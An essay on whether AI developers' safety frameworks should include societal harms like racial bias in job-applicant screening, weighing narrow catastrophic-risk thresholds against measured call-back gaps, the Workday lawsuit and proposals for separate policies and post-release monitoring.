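*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defines AI safety as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Under this definition, bias, loss of privacy and economic harm would be safety problems as much as terrorism is, and people would judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits. Harding and Kirk-Giannini care about the boundary because it affects which research gets attention and which experts take part in political debate. However, they are defining a field, and a safety framework is only one instrument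 within it, so a framework can leave out a harm without implying that the harm is unimportant.

The evidence for present harms is also stronger. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer that defends narrow commitments, conceded that even the most powerful models of the time could not pose the catastrophic risks it discussed. This is out of date for cyberattacks, now that OpenAI has rated Astra Critical. But harm that has already happened is mainly a reason to stop and repair it, which courts and regulators can also do. A safety framework is most useful for harms too severe to let happen before acting.

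The argument from thresholds is harder to answer. Silva and Oduro point out that most frameworks have no threshold for a model that performs worse for one racial group in housing or employment. Under those frameworks, an employee who wants to delay a release to fix such a bias has no rule to cite, so a fix depends on someone at the company caring enough to make it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) also notes that the frameworks give less emphasis to unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate images than to other risks.

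### The case for a short one

The Carnegie primer explains why a framework might need to be narrow. Under what it calls if-then commitments, a company can accept expensive duties because they apply only to models that cross a threshold, and it can develop other models without delay. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), also from the Carnegie Endowment, proposes just six capabilities that might deserve such a commitment, all because of catastrophic risks.

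A company with dozens of risk categories, each needing its own tests and staff, might fill in the forms without changing what it does. Safety engineers call this "paper safety", a term that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies to documents that only rubber-stamp a decision.

But a short list doesn't guarantee a strict framework. xAI's list is short, yet the final text of its framework dropped the thresholds. The lack of a perfect test is also a poor reason to leave out job loss. Barrett, Newman and colleagues advised developers in *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (2023) to track important risks even before anyone can measure them, and OpenAI's research category for nuclear weapons comes close to that.

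*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for concentrating on the frontier for two other reasons: only a few firms build these systems, so governments could oversee them without hiring a large new staff, and society is least prepared for what the newest models can do. These are good reasons to start with those firms, but a weaker guide to which harms they should track, since their models are also used to sort job applications.

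Some of the critics' own arguments support the objection that societal harms depend on the deployer, the organisation that puts a model to use. Kak wanted people to examine AI systems in the contexts where they are used. Feakins and colleagues describe a similar principle in aviation and nuclear power, where engineers argue that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. A developer testing a general-purpose model before release doesn't know what an employer will use it for, what cut-off score the employer will set, or whether a recruiter will check the results.

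However, a biological attack also depends on what somebody does with the model, and developers still accept responsibility for reducing that risk. Barrett and colleagues suggest, more usefully, that each organisation should handle the risks it is best placed to understand and address. For example, an employer can choose a different cut-off score, but usually only the developer can retrain the model.

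Opponents can add that discrimination, privacy and labour laws already apply. Some human-rights advocates partly agree. Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives* argues that the debate about existential risk has distracted people from real harm, and that governments should apply existing human rights standards to AI and make both developers and deployers assess their effects on rights. It calls for binding duties and remedies, which a company's own framework cannot supply.

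Existing law is slow, though, as shown by a case against Workday, which sells human-resources software. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, claiming that Workday's screening tools had rejected him 80 to 100 times because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. In June 2026 a federal judge in California let most of the disputed claims proceed, but *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, notes that she did not rule on whether discrimination took place. Workday told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". Three years after Mobley sued, the court is still some way from deciding who is responsible, and the case concerns a software vendor rather than a foundation model developer.

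Laws against discrimination can't alone be the reason for leaving it out of frontier safety frameworks, because the frameworks cover hacking and making biological weapons, which are also crimes. The argument works better if it relies on OpenAI's criterion about harms with no remedy, since a court can at least partly compensate someone who lost a job to discrimination.

### A gap of two percentage points

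Suppose thousands of employers use software built on the same foundation model to decide whom to call back. The software selects 40 per cent of applicants from most groups, but only 38 per cent of equally qualified applicants from one group. If 5 million people from that group apply in a year, they lose 100,000 call-backs. These numbers are illustrative, though the size of the gap is realistic, and a lost call-back is not always a lost job.

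*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models with matched pairs of invented candidates for about 6,000 real US job adverts. The candidates in each pair differed only in name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively white. The model saw one candidate at a time and had to answer yes or no to a call-back. Over 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, called back candidates with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. The study adapted the method of Kline, Rose and Walters, who had found a gap of 1.6 points when they sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American employers.

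So a developer can detect a gap this small before release at little cost, but deciding whether it is too large is harder. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, suggests dividing one group's success rate by another's and treating a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 as a sign of little disparity. In the example, the ratio is 38 divided by 40, or 0.95, which is well within that range. GPT-3.5-turbo would also have passed, with a ratio of about 0.98, because it said yes to 91 per cent of all candidates.

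The ratio also depends on how selective the employers are. If they called back 10 per cent of other applicants and 8 per cent of the group, the ratio would be 0.8, at the limit, but the group would still lose 100,000 call-backs. A threshold based on ratios can therefore miss a harm that is small for each applicant but affects millions of people. A threshold based on the number of people harmed would catch it, but the developer would have to forecast how many employers will use the model.

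If human recruiters would have treated the group 1.6 points worse without the model, the model adds 0.4 points, or 20,000 lost call-backs. Under OpenAI's "net new" criterion, only this added harm would count. Raman and colleagues reject that reasoning as an excuse, writing in their discussion of weapons risks that an existing unmitigated risk in any field doesn't justify the same carelessness in evaluating a model.

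Different tests can also give very different answers:

- *Who Gets the Callback?* asked several open models to choose between an equally qualified man and woman, and the share of women chosen ranged from 1.4 per cent to 87.3 per cent, depending on the model (*Who Gets the Callback?* (2025)). Gao and colleagues, who asked about one candidate at a time, found no gender gap larger than 5.8 points.
- According to *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the difference between men and women was much larger when testers asked whom to hire than when they asked who was qualified.
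- *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, at one cut-off score, Black women were 1.7 points more likely than white men to be hired and white women 1.4 points more likely, while Black men were 1.4 points less likely. With equal numbers of each, a test of race alone would show a gap of only about half a point and hide the disadvantage for Black men.

A test that changes only the name also can't detect indirect discrimination. The plaintiffs in the Workday case allege that the company's software filters people out through proxies such as gaps in their employment history, which could hurt applicants who have been ill. Two CVs that differ only in name would have the same gap and get the same score, so the model would look fair.

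Finding these effects would require data on real applicants, which other organisations hold.

| Who | What they could measure | When | What they could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Scores for matched CVs under a standard instruction | Before release | The model's training, or the uses it permits |
| Hiring-software company | How its product ranks real applicants at many employers | Once customers use it | Instructions, cut-off scores, choice of model |
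| Employer | Who got a call-back and who got the job | After each round of hiring | Whether and how to use the software |
| Court or regulator | Whatever they can order the others to hand over | Often years later | Penalties, compensation and future rules |

Most employers would never notice the gap. If 5,000 of them shared the 5 million applicants equally, each would see 1,000 people from the group and wrongly turn away 20. By a standard calculation, an employer would need about 9,000 applicants from the group, and as many others, for an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a two-percentage-point gap from chance. The hiring-software company could pool its customers' records, but it may have no reliable data on applicants' ethnicity, and a bad result would help anyone who wanted to sue.

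If the developer did find the gap, retraining the model to close it seems feasible. None of the 13 later models that Gao and colleagues tested significantly favoured white-sounding names, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on race or gender. No safety framework required this improvement, which supports the view that developers can fix such problems without a threshold.

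But nine of the later models favoured Black-sounding names, although two of those results were weak. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a gap of 3.01 points, larger than GPT-3.5-turbo's. Gao and colleagues suspect that later stages of training overcorrected, but their data can't prove it, and they tested only one model from 2023, so they can't say much about how older models behaved. A useful threshold would have to limit gaps in both directions.

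Withholding the whole model until it passed would be disproportionate, because most customers would use it for something other than hiring. Releasing the model but blocking it from screening job applications until the gap closed would be closer to what OpenAI does for biology. A company that runs the model on its own servers could partly enforce such a block. Meta could not have done so for Llama, because anyone can download its weights.

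### Between the two lists

A developer could keep its safety framework short and cover societal harm in a separate policy with its own thresholds and responses. Raman and colleagues have already drafted some of these thresholds, although they list them beside those for weapons and cyberattack. Their first draft, in November 2024, covered only risks from dangerous capabilities. They widened it after holding a workshop that December and seeing the second draft of the EU's code of practice, because they had come to think that harm would most probably build up from many AI systems working in important fields. Madhulika Srikumar, who led the Partnership on AI's guidance, took part in the consultations, though participants did not necessarily endorse the paper.

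The proposals vary in how usable they are. Under "toxicity", which includes sexual images of children and of adults who have not consented, a model crosses the line if it complies with requests for illegal content, which any developer could test for. For discrimination, Raman and colleagues combine a test of the model against industry standards with regular audits that compare outcomes between groups, including people who belong to more than one, but the industry would have to agree on the standards first. For economic disruption, a system crosses the line if it can displace a substantial number of jobs without adequate measures such as a basic income, leaving large groups destitute. No company could make a release decision on that basis, since governments decide whether people get a basic income.

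A separate policy for societal harms would let a developer match the response to the harm, for instance by blocking one use instead of halting development, and would let the staff who work on weapons risks stay focused on them. But separate rules could become weaker, as Oduro feared with NIST's separate category for discrimination.

Monitoring after release would suit harms that depend on how people use a model. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers have borrowed the safety case from engineering but focus too much on release, whereas engineers keep reassessing a system until it goes out of service. If Pratt and Tanjaya's division of labour were applied to hiring, the firms that run the hiring tools would collect the data, and the developer would combine and publish it. Pratt and Tanjaya also accept that attributing a social effect to one model may be impossible, so they suggest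 tracking broader indicators, such as changes in the workforce. Monitoring would find the 100,000 lost call-backs only after people had lost them, and the developer would need to have promised in advance what it would do about them.

The least demanding proposal is to require companies to explain each exclusion. Stelling and colleagues already grade companies on this, and accept three kinds of justification: published research or scientific consensus, the company's own threat modelling if it is open about it, or validation by named outside experts. The requirement also applies to severe risks. NVIDIA lists discrimination, but they gave it only 10 per cent because it left out loss of control and automated AI research without giving a reason.

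A developer that left out hiring bias would have to explain why, for example by stating that its tests found a gap below a certain size and that courts can compensate the victims. Outsiders could then check the first claim with a test like Gao and colleagues' and dispute the second by pointing to how long the Workday case has taken. But the developer would not have to change its decision, and it could meet the requirement with one vague paragraph unless somebody assessed its explanation.
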